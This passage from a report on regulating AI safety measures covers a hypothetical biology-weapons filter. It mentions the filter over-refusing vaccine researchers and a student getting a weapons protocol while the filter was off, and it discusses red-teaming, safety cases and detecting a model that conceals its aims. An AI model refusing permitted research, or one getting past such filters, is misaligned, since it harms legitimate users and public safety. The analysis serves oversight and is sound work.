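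If reviewers approve the filter but sound measurements show that it works badly, the measurements should take precedence, because they show directly what the reviewers were predicting. Whether any of the reviewers' conclusions still hold depends on what they claimed. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that a single failure in testing completely refutes a proof that a program has no such faults. A claim about a failure rate can still be true after a failure. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure, or about 6,600 if one of them fails. One leaked protocol would therefore disprove the claim that nobody can get past the filter, but not the claim that fewer than one novice in 20 can.

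The regulator should also look again at the reviewers' other conclusions. If they approved the filter because they believed it ran in every product, and it didn't, everything else they based on that belief is in doubt.

A stricter rule would require both the measurements and the expert review to be favourable. Suppose each is favourable for 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. The regulator would then approve only 4% of unsafe models, but would wrongly reject 19% of safe ones, up from 10%. The stricter rule is justified where a mistake could start an epidemic, but probably not where it would mean a few badly worded answers.

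### Keeping both kinds of evidence in a safety case

A safety case gives the regulator one place for test results, expert opinions and objections. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The structure makes it easier to see which conclusions are affected when a piece of evidence changes, and where two people disagree. A case for the filter could rest on four claims:

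1. The filter runs in every product. The evidence is the developer's logs, which auditors have sampled.
2. No more than one novice in 20 gets a usable answer within 40 hours. The evidence is a timed test.
3. Few attackers persist for longer. The evidence is mostly expert judgement.
4. The developer repairs a new weakness within a month. The evidence is drills and an expert review of the repair team.

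All four must be true, so doubts about them add up. If each has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined one small part of a safety case about cyber attacks. That part had seven components, and they found that 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in components that depend on judgements about the future.

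When a safety measure depends on several steps in sequence, the chance that they all succeed can be surprisingly low. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report reworks an example about taking a dangerous AI system offline within a week. The estimated chance of detecting a new kind of attack within a day was 48%. The chance of then updating the safety case within five days was 81%, and the chance of then removing the system within another day was 56%. Multiplying these gives only about a 22% chance of completing all three steps on time. Improving detection would help most, because it is the weakest step.

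The safety case should also record unresolved doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these by the risk they pose. The developer must fix or reduce significant doubts. Minor doubts are acceptable if they are few enough to keep their combined risk low, and negligible ones are acceptable even in large numbers. For the filter, its performance in an untested language with a million users would be a significant doubt, while a spelling mistake in its warning message would be negligible. The record should include, for each doubt, the person responsible, the evidence that would settle it and the date of the next check.

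The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wrote three countercases and looked for past events that contradicted its claims. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though nobody had hidden anything.

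Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they create false confidence.

### Scoring reviewers

Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, the next one deserves about 95% confidence. A regulator could similarly check its reviewers' stated confidence against later results.

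Suppose a reviewer gives the filter a 90% chance of withstanding a new red team for 40 hours. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reviewer scores 0.01 if the filter holds and 0.81 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Scoring only the failures of approved models would encourage reviewers to reject everything, so the score has to include wrong rejections too.

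The regulator should keep separate scores for tests and incidents. Tests produce results within weeks, while incidents measure harm more directly but may take years to appear or never come to light. A reviewer may also be good at predicting red-team results but poor at judging whether a model conceals its aims.

There are still too few cases to score reviewers' verdicts on whole models. METR has published only a handful of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. To tell an independent reviewer who approves 20% of unsafe models from a captured one who approves 80%, the regulator would need each reviewer's verdicts on about seven models that later proved unsafe. If one model in ten is unsafe, each reviewer would have to review about 70 models. If the captured reviewer approved only 40% of unsafe models, each would have to review nearly 800. Overall approval rates would not help much either, because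 the independent reviewer in the first comparison would approve 83% of all models and the captured one about 94%.

Some verdicts can never be scored properly. If a reviewer rejects a model and the developer repairs it, nobody finds out whether the original would have caused harm. An unsafe model may also go years without causing a visible incident, and until it does, a reviewer who wrongly approved it would get a good score.

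Scoring each claim separately would supply more cases. A review with 20 checkable predictions gives the regulator 20 results, though some will be right or wrong together because they share an assumption. Planted mistakes would add more. The regulator should start collecting these records now, since it can't reconstruct an honest forecast after everyone knows the result.

### A verdict on the biology filter

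Suppose investigators find that the student obtained the weapons protocol through a business account in the second month after release, before engineers had switched the filter on for business customers. The timed test took place after 12 months, as the developer had promised, and four of 100 novices obtained a usable answer.

If the regulator had no earlier view about the filter's failure rate, that result gives about a 57% chance that the true rate is no more than 5%. Four of the five biologists who then reviewed the filter approved it. An independent approval with a ratio of 4.5 would raise the 57% to about 86%. But the panel relied heavily on the same timed test, so the regulator uses its own judgement to set the ratio at 1.5, which gives about 67%.

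The verdict should also admit what its authors don't know. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, recommend that decision-makers state what they do not understand and whether it matters. The regulator's verdict could read:

> This safety measure failed the standard that the developer set before release. The filter was off for business customers for two months, when the limit was one day, and a student obtained a complete weapons protocol during that time. It also refused 3% of vaccine researchers' questions, when the limit was 2%. Where the filter was on, it made weapons advice much harder to get from this model. Within 40 hours, 4 of 100 novices obtained a usable answer, compared with 31 of 100 without the filter. The limit was 5. The true rate with the filter could be as high as 9%, and we put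 the chance that it is within the limit at about two in three. We cannot show that the filter made the public safer. When novices could use any available model, 25 of 100 succeeded with this filter on and 33 of 100 with it off, a difference that could be due to chance. We also do not know how many people tried to use this model to build a weapon, or how many of those it refused got help elsewhere, so we cannot say whether the filter has prevented an attack. Four of the five biologists on our panel judged the filter adequate against novices. The fifth objected that 40 hours is too short to represent a determined attacker. No test has resolved this objection, so our findings do not apply to people who persist for longer. The developer should keep the filter on, prove each week that it runs in every product, and reduce the number of harmless questions it refuses. Within six months, it should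 complete a longer test with more skilled attackers. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is for elected representatives to decide.
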